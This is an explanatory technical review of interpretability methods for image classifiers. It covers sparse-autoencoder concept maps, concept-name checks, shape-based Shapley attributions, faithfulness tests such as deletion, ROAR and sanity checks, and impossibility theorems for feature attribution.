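Here σ sets most of the amounts to zero, for instance by keeping only the 32 largest. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Ordinary sparse dictionary learning solves a separate optimisation problem for every patch, while a trained autoencoder computes the amounts in one pass. The large dictionary is meant to separate concepts that share the same neurons.

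The maps often have holes. One concept may cover part of a lawn while another covers the patches in between. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, October 2026) traces this to the training objective, which treats every patch separately. Shuffling a picture's patches would not change the objective, so nothing in it favours a connected region over scattered pieces.

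The autoencoder could represent four patches of grass in a row with concept A throughout, or alternate between A and B. Both solutions use one concept per patch, so they are equally sparse. The group's alternative, Spatial-SAE, adds a penalty for differences between neighbours. If each patch uses its concept in an amount of 1, the squared differences between neighbours add up to 0 for the first solution and 6 for the second. A separate set of concepts for local details, such as boundaries and small objects, has the opposite penalty, which favours contrast between neighbours.

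Spatial-SAE recovered known concepts from artificial data better than a standard autoencoder in 288 of 300 settings. Mencattini and colleagues also tested it on photographs with labelled regions, using the activity of DINOv2, an image model trained without class labels. They measured how well the best single concept detected each labelled class, as a percentage of the score of a detector trained on the labels. For one common type of autoencoder, Spatial-SAE raised this from 57.5% to 65.4%. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also rated the maps higher, but no people rated them.

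Spatial-SAE usually reproduces the activity less accurately than the standard autoencoder, especially where the activity changes sharply from one patch to the next. The standard autoencoder explained 37 percentage points more of the variation there, compared with 11 where the activity changed slowly. Mencattini and colleagues accept this because they care more about recognisable concepts than about reconstruction. The loss could be serious for explaining a classifier, because the evidence behind a decision may occupy only a patch or two, like a small source tag in the corner of a horse photograph.

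In *Structuring Sparsity* (June 2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues blame a different assumption, that a concept is a single direction. A curve can have any orientation, so an autoencoder limited to single directions needs a separate concept for each range of angles. Their block-sparse featurizers give each concept a block of several directions and keep only the k most active blocks. A block's strength shows how much of the concept is present, and the position within the block shows which variety it is.

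In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, single neurons and single autoencoder concepts each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations. One block covered all the orientations and encoded the angle as a position within the block. In DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when 16 were available. Fel and colleagues also rendered twelve 3D models under a moving sun. They found one block that tracked the amount of sunlight and another that tracked the shadows, regardless of the object.

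On artificial data, the blocks reproduced between 93% and 97% of the variation in each known concept, compared with 53% for a standard autoencoder. But the data consisted of sums of low-dimensional shapes, as the method assumes, so the size of this lead is weak evidence about real networks. The DINOv3 results are more informative. With 64 active blocks, maps from four-dimensional blocks were about five times smoother than maps from single directions. The block featurizers also process each patch separately, so separate processing cannot be the only cause of fragmented maps.

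A block needs a richer display than an ordinary heatmap. Fel and colleagues use colour to show position within the block, so a rabbit's nose and eyes get different hues inside a single "face" concept. A block is also harder to describe in words, because a curve block needs an angle as well as a name.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 do not produce class scores. These experiments show which concepts their activity contains, but a classifier built on them might ignore most of those concepts.

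### Checking the concepts against human labels

If people have already labelled the pictures, researchers can test whether a concept's name fits. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues used bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes and everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They counted a concept as present whenever its amount was above zero and compared this with the labels.

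Klotz and colleagues measure how well concepts match an attribute with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of labelled cases that are detected. If one concept responds to half of all striped bellies and to nothing else, these shares are 1 and 0.5, and the F1 score is 0.67. Adding a second concept that responds only to the other half would raise the score to 1. They therefore let several concepts jointly stand for an attribute. This consistently worked better than choosing one, so a single human word often corresponds to several concepts in the autoencoder. When they allowed up to 20 concepts per attribute, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten.

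A concept may still match a label only because it responds to the surrounding context. The concept that best matched "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis scenes, at least one of which had no visible ball. To test for this, the group used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as a bird's breast from solid to spotted, or to remove one object from a scene. After checking the results, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scene images. When a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted, the concepts matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off.

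The two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. For one type of autoencoder trained on the birds, the match with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 concepts, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. All the autoencoders matched the labels much less well than detectors trained directly on the labels, so the activity contained information that the concepts missed.

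A popular measure of whether a concept responds to similar pictures hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. The response to edited pictures did distinguish them, falling almost to zero in the untrained autoencoders. Edited pictures are therefore much better evidence than a gallery of the photographs that activate a concept most strongly.

The concepts matched to "orange upperparts" also responded to birds with orange underparts, so they had captured the colour but not the part of the body. This mismatch is particularly relevant to explanations that combine a name with a location. These autoencoders worked on one vector for the whole picture, so they had no map that could have exposed the error. Some mismatches came from incorrect labels, and a rare attribute, purple underparts, had no matching concept.

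### From the decision back to the picture

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start with the decision and look for names last. They work with the numbers that enter a classifier's final layer, which they call features. Each feature adds a known amount to every class score. The method sorts the features by how much they add to the predicted class's score, then adds them one at a time until that class has the highest score.

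Suppose "wheel" adds 6 to the "bicycle" score and 7 to the "motorcycle" score, "frame" adds 4 and 1, and "pedals" adds 2 and 0. With the wheel alone, "motorcycle" leads by 7 to 6. Adding the frame puts "bicycle" ahead by 10 to 8, so the method stops with these two features. The resulting set is sufficient but not always minimal, since in this case the frame alone would have been enough.

The median number of selected features on ImageNet was one for ResNet-50, three for a standard vision transformer, four for ConvNeXt and seven for Swin. Like small sets of pixels, these features explain which class the model ranked first but may leave most of its confidence in that class unexplained.

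Next, VisionLogic turns each selected feature into a predicate, a statement that is either true or false. For a positive feature, the threshold is its lowest value among the training pictures of the class in which it was selected. The feature counts as active in any picture where it reaches that threshold. Features are active much more often than they are selected. One of the transformer's predicates was active in 78% of the training pictures of its class, but its feature was selected in only 10%.

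Finally, the method locates each predicate by blurring boxes around the brightest areas of a heatmap for that feature. If the predicate stays active, the method also blurs areas with weaker responses until the predicate switches off. This tests the link between region and feature directly, although Geng and colleagues note that the blur itself may cause part of the change. The published overlays highlight only the foreground object inside the boxes, a smaller region that the group did not test separately.

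People then name the predicates by looking for what the regions have in common. In ResNet-50, one predicate responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular, and a second predicate also marked fox ears. Names and predicates therefore may not match one to one. Despite its title, this version of VisionLogic does not combine predicates into rules with "and" or "or". The classifier's own weighted sum still makes the decision.

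### Choosing parts that have a description

The other route is to start from parts that can be described before the classifier sees them. The choice of parts matters even for a heatmap that doesn't name them, because credit depends on where the boundaries fall. For the bicycle classifier that accepts either wheel, each wheel has a Shapley value of 1/2. If a grid line cuts the front wheel in two, and the classifier needs both halves to recognise it, the rear wheel gets 2/3 and each half of the front wheel gets 1/6. The front wheel's total credit falls from 1/2 to 1/3 only because of where the grid line was drawn.

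*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, September 2026) uses shapes in the picture as the parts. For a greyscale picture, the method moves a brightness threshold from dark to light and collects the connected regions on either side of it, filling any holes. Any two shapes are either separate or nested one inside the other. Each shape gets one of eight size levels, from less than 1% of the picture to at least half of it, and one of six labels: elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex. Kernel SHAP then estimates the Shapley values, replacing hidden shapes with mid-grey.

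MorphoSHAP can present its output as a heatmap or as a sentence, for example that a large elongated structure and a small circle support the prediction. Because the labels mean the same thing in every image, it can also average their contributions over a class. The evidence for industrial zones in satellite images came mostly from complex shapes, while the evidence for spiral galaxies came from rectangular cores and complex arms.

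Prabhakaran and colleagues also ran Kernel SHAP on superpixels, which nearly isolates the effect of the choice of parts. The table shows deletion scores (lower is better) and insertion scores (higher is better), averaged over three networks.

| Pictures | Deletion, superpixels | Deletion, shapes | Insertion, superpixels | Insertion, shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
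| Galaxies | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Satellite images | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Birds | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Tissue | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Shapes do better than superpixels in every comparison except insertion for the bird images, where the two are equal. Their advantage on deletion is largest for satellite images, which contain fields with clear outlines, while their advantage on insertion is largest for tissue images. Prabhakaran and colleagues expect the method to work less well when a classifier relies on fine texture.

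Nested shapes complicate the credits, because showing a large shape also shows every smaller shape inside it. Suppose a small circle lies inside a large rectangle, and the circle alone determines the output. Showing either shape, or both, gives an output of 1, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. The sentence would then cite the large rectangle as evidence, although only the circle inside it matters. The heatmap is less misleading, because each pixel gets the sum of the credits of all the shapes that contain it, which is 1 inside the circle and 1/2 in the rest of the rectangle.

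Shape labels are more reliable than concept names because a fixed rule can assign them from a part's outline, but they convey less. A "small circle" could be a wheel, a clock face or an eye, so the viewer still has to look at the picture to find out which.

### Concepts that need each other

A list of named contributions is still a sum, even though it looks like a fuller account of the decision than a heatmap. For Interpretable Basis Decomposition, the sum is exact if it includes the remainder, because the network's last layer adds the contributions together. Any dependence between parts of the image arises in the earlier layers, where the network computes the amounts to be added.

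In the bicycle classifier that needs both wheels, an earlier layer might produce "wheel" activity at each wheel only if the other is also visible. The decomposition would then show one "wheel" heatmap with two bright spots and a contribution of 100%. The classifier that adds up the wheels could produce the same heatmap and percentage. To tell them apart, we would have to mask the rear wheel and recompute the heatmap. The bright spot on the front wheel would disappear in the first classifier and remain in the second.

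When the concepts come from an earlier layer, they can interact in the layers above. The interaction formula for parts also applies to concepts if f(S) is the output when only the concepts in S keep their amounts. For "fur" and "muzzle", it requires four runs of the upper layers: with both concepts, each one alone, and neither.

The result depends on how the dictionary divides the activity. If an autoencoder has split "wheel" into two concepts that usually occur together, and either is enough for the layers above, their interaction is negative even though the picture contains only one relevant thing. Like covering a patch with a black square, setting a concept's amount to zero can also create a pattern of activity that no photograph would produce.

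## How can a visualisation be checked against the classifier?

Researchers check a heatmap by changing the image or the network and seeing whether the output or the map changes as it should, because there is no list of correct answers to compare the heatmap with. Most tests hide parts of the image, which, like removing a concept, risks giving the classifier an input unlike any photograph.

### Deletion and insertion curves

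Deletion and insertion scores measure how the classifier's confidence changes as parts of the image are hidden (deletion) or revealed (insertion), starting with those the heatmap ranks most important. Each score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of the image hidden or revealed, so a good heatmap scores low on deletion and high on insertion.

Suppose a picture has four equal patches, two showing one wheel each and two showing background, and a heatmap ranks the wheel patches first. The table shows the outputs of the three imaginary bicycle classifiers at the start and after each step.

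| Classifier | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 |
| OR | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Adding | 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |

Each step covers a quarter of the picture, so the area under the curve for that step is a quarter of the average output at its two ends. For the adding classifier, deletion gives 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25. A heatmap that ranked the background first would get 0.75.

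No ranking could do better for any of the three classifiers, yet the deletion scores range from 0.125 to 0.375. The scores are useful for comparing two maps of the same decision, but a difference in scores between two classifiers or two pictures may have nothing to do with the quality of the maps. The curves also depend only on the ranking, so credits of 0.9 and 0.1 for the wheels would get the same scores as credits of 0.6 and 0.4.

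*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion score of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network no longer recognises the bird at all. This is exact only if the confidence stays at 1 until 27% of the pixels are removed and then drops straight to 0. A confidence that starts at 0.54 and falls steadily, reaching 0 only when every pixel has been removed, also gives a score of 0.27.

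Some researchers normalise the scores to allow for differences in confidence between images. This works only if the classifier's output on the intact image differs enough from its output on the baseline. In *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), which compares six networks for monitoring drivers' eyes, only 49 of 500 images met this condition for all six.

### What replaces the hidden parts

Confidence can also fall because the replacement misleads the classifier, as the black squares did in the flatworm photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval region revealed on a plain background for a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred copy of the picture, which raised the scores of all the methods they tested. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

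Blacking out and blurring the removed patches both bias the check. Black patches add edges that can make almost any removal look important. Blurred patches still show some of the image, which can make a few unblurred patches look sufficient on their own. Shitole and colleagues found smaller sufficient sets with blur than with black, and Jiang and colleagues counted seven times as many subexplanations for one network with blur as with grey.

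Imputation and attention masking are meant to avoid both problems. Imputation estimates the hidden pixels from the visible ones. Attention masking excludes the hidden patches from a vision transformer's attention computation, so they need no replacement.

### A breast MRI classifier under four kinds of masking

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* measured how much the choice of masking matters. It used a vision transformer to classify breast scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". The table shows deletion scores for four methods and for patches hidden in random order. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both weight the transformer's attention by the gradient of the class score.

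| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beats random removal by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random removal by 0.176 and HiResCAM by 0.095. Someone who tested only with black patches would wrongly conclude that HiResCAM's maps contain no information about this classifier.

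The black patches were far darker than anything in the test scans. With them, random removal scored 0.355, close to the one-third confidence of a guess among three classes. A few black patches were probably enough to ruin the prediction wherever they were placed.

The best argument for attention masking is that it adds no such patches. The wider gap between the methods and random removal is weaker evidence, because a test can also separate methods for the wrong reasons. Attention masking cannot be used on convolutional networks, and even a transformer may react oddly to missing patches if it was trained only on complete scans.

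Which of the two leading methods scores higher also depends on the test. With attention masking, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM tie on deletion. Gradient Attention Rollout leads by 0.007 if only the first 30% of removals count, and Grad-CAM leads by 0.016 on insertion. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so these results don't establish which is better. The paper also reports deletion scores of both 0.412 and 0.445 for one version of another method, GMAR, in what appears to be the same test, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

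Averaging the maps over classes caused a larger reversal. Plain attention rollout draws the same map for every class, which puts it at a disadvantage against methods that explain one class. For a fairer comparison, the study averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to random removal and worse than attention rollout's 0.413. People don't normally use Grad-CAM this way, but the result shows how much of its advantage came from explaining a specific class.

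All these figures come from one network, and the ranking may differ for others. The network classified 57% of 116 test scans correctly. This low accuracy does not invalidate a test of faithfulness, because a map should match what the network does even when the network is wrong.

### Removal with retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) deal with unfamiliar masks by training a new network on masked pictures. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

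1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. Replace a fixed share of each picture's highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower the accuracy, the better the heatmaps.

Removing 90% of the pixels of ImageNet photographs at random cut the original ResNet-50's accuracy from 77% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on the altered photographs reached 64%. The photographs still held enough information for a new network to do well, so most of the original network's failure came from how unlike its training images they were.

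They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four were informative, and deliberately ranked the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as inputs were removed, which made this worst possible ranking look useful. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all twelve uninformative inputs, 75% of the total, had been removed.

Hooker and colleagues tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. Across three collections of photographs, removing the pixels that these methods ranked highest harmed accuracy less than removing random pixels. A simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network, did at least as well as all three. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the picture, was no improvement. But squaring the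 maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, worked much better than choosing pixels at random.

However, ROAR does not test the original network. Suppose a classifier uses only the front wheel of a bicycle, although the rear wheel would work equally well. A faithful map marks the front wheel. When that wheel is removed, a new network can learn to use the rear wheel, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant parts have gone. That would not help here, because the map assigns no importance to the rear wheel and so need not rank it above the background.

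### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

Retraining also lets a network learn the class from the shape of the removed area. Rong and colleagues measured this leak on CIFAR-10 by training networks only on masks, which show which pixels a method selected but not their colours. The best network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. The leak could partly explain why several methods did worse than random removal in ROAR, since the shape of a random mask doesn't depend on the class.

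Rong and colleagues make the mask harder to detect by estimating each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

x = (sum of the four direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the four diagonal neighbours) / 12

If the direct neighbours are all 60 and the diagonal ones are all 30, the missing pixel gets 40 + 10 = 50. When some neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the filled areas by their exact relationship to their neighbours.

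Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0. For example, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other. With the new filling method, the correlation rose to 0.61 when the classifier was retrained and 0.58 when it was not.

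Retraining also became less important. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels. Rong and colleagues therefore leave retraining out of their test, ROAD (remove and debias), which took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

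### Smooth maps get better scores

Agreement between two orders of removal does not prove that either ranking is right, because both could share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) identify one such bias in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (ROAR). They removed half of each bird photograph without using any information about the classifier. Retrained networks were still 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle. ROAR would therefore score the rectangle as a much better explanation of the classifier's decisions, although neither choice of pixels explains them.

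Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps, which improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, across three image datasets. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth. In an earlier ROAR experiment, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that its own method scored slightly below Grad-CAM but matched it after its maps were smoothed.

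Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier. Song and colleagues use two-pixel images to illustrate the problem, where only the first pixel determines the correct label. Suppose a method marks whichever pixel a given classifier relies on. Replacing all its maps with one that always marks the first pixel improves the ROAR score, even though the map no longer depends on the classifier.

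Pixel-level maps are noisy, so blurring them by averaging neighbouring values may make an important region easier to find. But when a method with smooth maps outscores one with grainy maps, the smoothness may be the whole reason. In Song and colleagues' experiments, differences in smoothness accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. They recommend reporting a map's smoothness along with its score. Blurring all the maps to the same degree before comparing them would be a more direct check.

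### Overlap with labelled objects

Localisation tests compare a heatmap with an object that people have outlined. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the box around the object. The result should be compared with chance, since if the box fills 60% of the picture, a random point would hit it 60% of the time.

Even a result far above chance measures plausibility more than faithfulness. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a map that correctly marks the water counts as a miss. Overlap is good evidence only when we have another reason to believe the classifier uses the object.

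Overlap and faithfulness can also lead to different conclusions in practice. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary classifiers with networks trained to represent pictures of the same class similarly. Heatmaps for the latter tended to be more faithful, but the results for overlap with outlined objects were inconclusive.

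### Scrambling the network

Researchers can alter the network instead of the picture and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the learned weights of an ImageNet classifier with random numbers, working down from the output layer in 17 stages. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change considerably.

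The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did, even with all the weights scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can't help anyone find errors in what the trained network has learned.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the pixels' credit. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, because the method multiplies an average gradient by the pixel values, and even random numbers multiplied by a picture of a bird still look like a bird. The ranking of pixels by absolute credit also stayed similar. With the signs included, however, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The result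 also depends on the measure of similarity. On a measure that compares local image structure, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backprop's did, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing.

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backprop still gave positive credit to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily accept the resulting map as an explanation. They compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, which often marks the object simply because objects have edges.

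Later studies found that the results depend on how the test is set up. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to scrambled weights, but the outcome depended on how the random weights were chosen. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method passed with a small network and artificial pictures, so the test could not distinguish between them.

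*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises the most serious objection, arguing that the task can distort the result. If a picture contains only one object, there may be little else for a map to mark, whatever the network has learned. The paper's revised tests use pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop passed. The original result for Guided Backprop on ImageNet still holds, but it does not show that the method ignores the network on every task.

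Passing these tests is weak evidence. A program that used the network's weights to generate random dots would pass, because new weights would produce new dots. Sarpong and Commey also note that small changes to a picture can alter its map without altering the classifier's decision. The tests would not detect this because they leave the picture unchanged.

### Pictures with a known answer

The revised tests also check whether a map is right. The study put a digit and a geometric shape in the same picture, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the correct map differs between the two networks. An edge detector would fail because it would mark both objects for both networks. The gradient-based maps marked the object that determined the label, and looked clearly different from the maps from a random network.

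Since only one object predicts the label, a network that does well on new pictures must be using it. The test therefore avoids masking and human guesses about what the network uses. But it shows which object matters, not which part of it. A network might recognise a 7 by its top bar or by its corner, and a map that marked the whole digit would pass either way. Methods that work on such simple pictures may also fail on photographs, where several overlapping cues can support the same class.

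### Testing whether a group acts together

Deletion, insertion, ROAR and ROAD all reduce an explanation to a ranking of pixels. Suppose one method reports the two wheels as a group that acts together, while another reports them as independent parts. Both rank the wheels above the background, so they get the same scores. MoXI and H-Sets do well on such tests, which shows that they find important pixels, but not that the pixels in a group depend on each other.

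Deletion and insertion scores do give some information about interactions if both tests use the same baseline. In the table of bicycle classifiers, the two scores add up to 0.75 for AND, 1.25 for OR and 1 for the adding classifier. After any number of steps, the insertion picture shows the highest-ranked parts and the deletion picture shows all the others. If these two sets of parts contribute independently, the classifier's outputs for the two pictures add up to f(N) + f(∅), which is 1 here. A lower total means that, on average, each set has less effect without the other, and a higher total means that they can replace each other. This method would not work for Petsiuk and colleagues' scores, because their two tests use different baselines. The total also can't identify which group of parts is responsible, because it averages over every point at which the ranking can be divided.

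A direct test can use the definition of an interaction. Let G be the reported group, and let C be a set of other parts that stay visible. The joint effect of G in this context is

J(G, C) = Σ_{T⊆G} (−1)^{|G|−|T|} f(C ∪ T)

If C is empty, J is the Harsanyi dividend. If J is zero for every C, the group does not interact in the non-additive sense that Mehrotra and colleagues use.

Measuring J in every context is infeasible for a photograph, and masking could make it differ from zero even for unrelated parts. A practical test would therefore need controls:

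1. Choose the group first, then measure J with everything else hidden, with everything else visible, and with several random selections visible.
2. Build control groups by replacing one member with an outside part of similar size, position and individual credit.
3. Compare the absolute size of J for the reported group and the controls. Averaging the signed values could hide an interaction that changes sign, as in the any-two-of-three bicycle.
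4. Repeat the comparison with a different way of hiding parts.

If the reported group does no better than its controls, there is no good evidence that its members belong together. The test is practical only for small groups, because each added part doubles the number of runs. A group of thousands of pixels would first have to be divided into a few larger pieces, and the result would apply only to those pieces.

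Artificial pictures could show whether the test itself works. One network could be trained to output 1 only if a picture contains both a circle and a square, and another to output 1 if it contains at least one of them. The pictures would come in four versions, with both shapes, only the circle, only the square, or neither. If the networks' outputs are close to the 0 or 1 their rules require, the interaction calculated from these four versions, without masking, is close to 1 for the first network and −1 for the second. Researchers could then hide the shapes with black, blur, imputation or attention masking and see which method gives interactions closest to these values. For photographs, an image generator could produce the four versions by removing one object, the other or both, but people would have to check that it had changed nothing else.

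## What can no heatmap guarantee?

A heatmap can score well on faithfulness tests and still mislead someone who uses it to predict how the classifier would respond to a slightly different picture. For Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, this limit is mathematical, so a better implementation can't remove it. A separate limit applies to any single ranking of the parts meant to hold for every equally good classifier.

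### Equal credit, opposite behaviour

Suppose a classifier's output depends only on x, the brightness of one region. The baseline is x = 0, and the picture has x = 1, which still leaves room for the region to become brighter. Here are two possible classifiers:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the picture. A complete method must assign credit that adds up to this difference, and there is only one region, so the region gets a credit of 1 in both cases. But if the region gets brighter and x increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 while g falls to 0.88. Positive credit therefore does not guarantee that brightening a region would raise the output.

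Integrated Gradients measures the slope of g along the path from the baseline to the picture, where it falls from 3 to −1, but keeps only the average, which is 1. Measuring interactions would not help either, because a single region has no other region to interact with. Any method that only compares the region fully visible with the region replaced by the baseline must give the same result for f and g.

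A region can also get different credit under two classifiers that behave identically near the picture. Let h(x) equal 0.5 until x reaches 0.5, and x after that. Near the picture, h equals f, but h rises by only 0.5 from the baseline, so the region gets half as much credit as it does under f.

### The theorem and its premises

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such pairs exist under four conditions:

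1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, every input gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.
2. The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the reader is asking about. A black baseline meets this condition for small changes to a bright pixel.
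3. The reader knows only that the classifier belongs to a rich class of functions. The class must be able to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces further away, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.
4. The reader wants to infer from the credits alone how the output changes when an input changes a little.

Suppose the reader has to decide whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the output. Let p_rise be the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable classifier whose output rises, and p_fall the same for classifiers whose output falls. The theorem states that

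p_rise + p_fall ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0, so the credits guarantee nothing better than guessing. The same bound holds for deciding whether the output responds to the pixel at all.

The proof builds a classifier with any chosen local behaviour and any chosen credit. Suppose the output is 1 at x = 1 and has a slope of −1 between 0.9 and 1.1, so it is 1.1 at x = 0.9. If a straight line joins that point to an output of 0 at the baseline, the region gets a credit of 1. If the line goes to an output of 5 instead, the credit is −4, even though the classifier behaves the same way near the picture. For many pixels, the proof sums one such function per pixel, and linearity ensures that each pixel keeps its own credit. This also extends the result to groups of pixels.

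These counterexamples contain no interactions, so unlike in the bicycle example, the credits fail even when every part contributes independently.

### What falls outside the theorem

If the classifier is linear, its slope is the same everywhere and equals the credit divided by the change in the input. Credits can also answer questions about replacing a part with the baseline, because those questions concern the change that credits measure. When the output is a sum of separate contributions, a part's credit is exactly what the output loses when the baseline replaces that part. This no longer holds when parts interact. In the OR bicycle example, each wheel has a Shapley value of 1/2, but hiding one wheel doesn't change the output.

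The theorem does not cover a black pixel when the baseline is also black, but such a pixel gets zero credit even if the classifier would respond strongly to brightening it.

The theorem does not cover the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which are not complete and linear in the required sense, or Grad-CAM and RISE, which lack completeness. The gradient correctly distinguishes f from g at x = 1 because it measures the slope there. But methods outside the theorem can still be unreliable, since a slope may hold only for a tiny change in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that it is still mathematically unclear when masking methods such as RISE and structured attention graphs can be trusted.

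### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem is about the worst-case classifier in a huge class, whereas training produces a particular kind of network, so real classifiers may rarely behave like g. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure from the training data or the learning algorithm could make attributions more useful in practice, but they offer two kinds of evidence that it often doesn't.

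The first is a calculation for a very simple class of functions, axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a suitable spread of baselines, a complete and linear credit at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. For example, let n = 2 and let the baseline values have mean 0 and mean square 0.75. The credit is then 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. Failures can therefore be common, but trained networks are not random draws from this class.

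The second kind of evidence comes from trained networks. The group trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. For each input, they asked whether increasing or decreasing it gave a higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images all five methods were close to guessing.

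The image result is weaker support for the theorem than it seems, because methods that don't meet the theorem's premises also failed. The task was probably hard for another reason. The test changed single pixels, and one pixel usually has very little effect on a convolutional network. Changing whole regions would be closer to how people read heatmaps.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a reader must know about a model for its explanations to be useful. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. By this standard, the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, since such a function can have any slope at one point and bend away immediately. The gradient becomes informative if its size and rate of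 change have known limits. For example, if the slope is 1 at the image and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the output must keep rising for a distance of at least 0.5.

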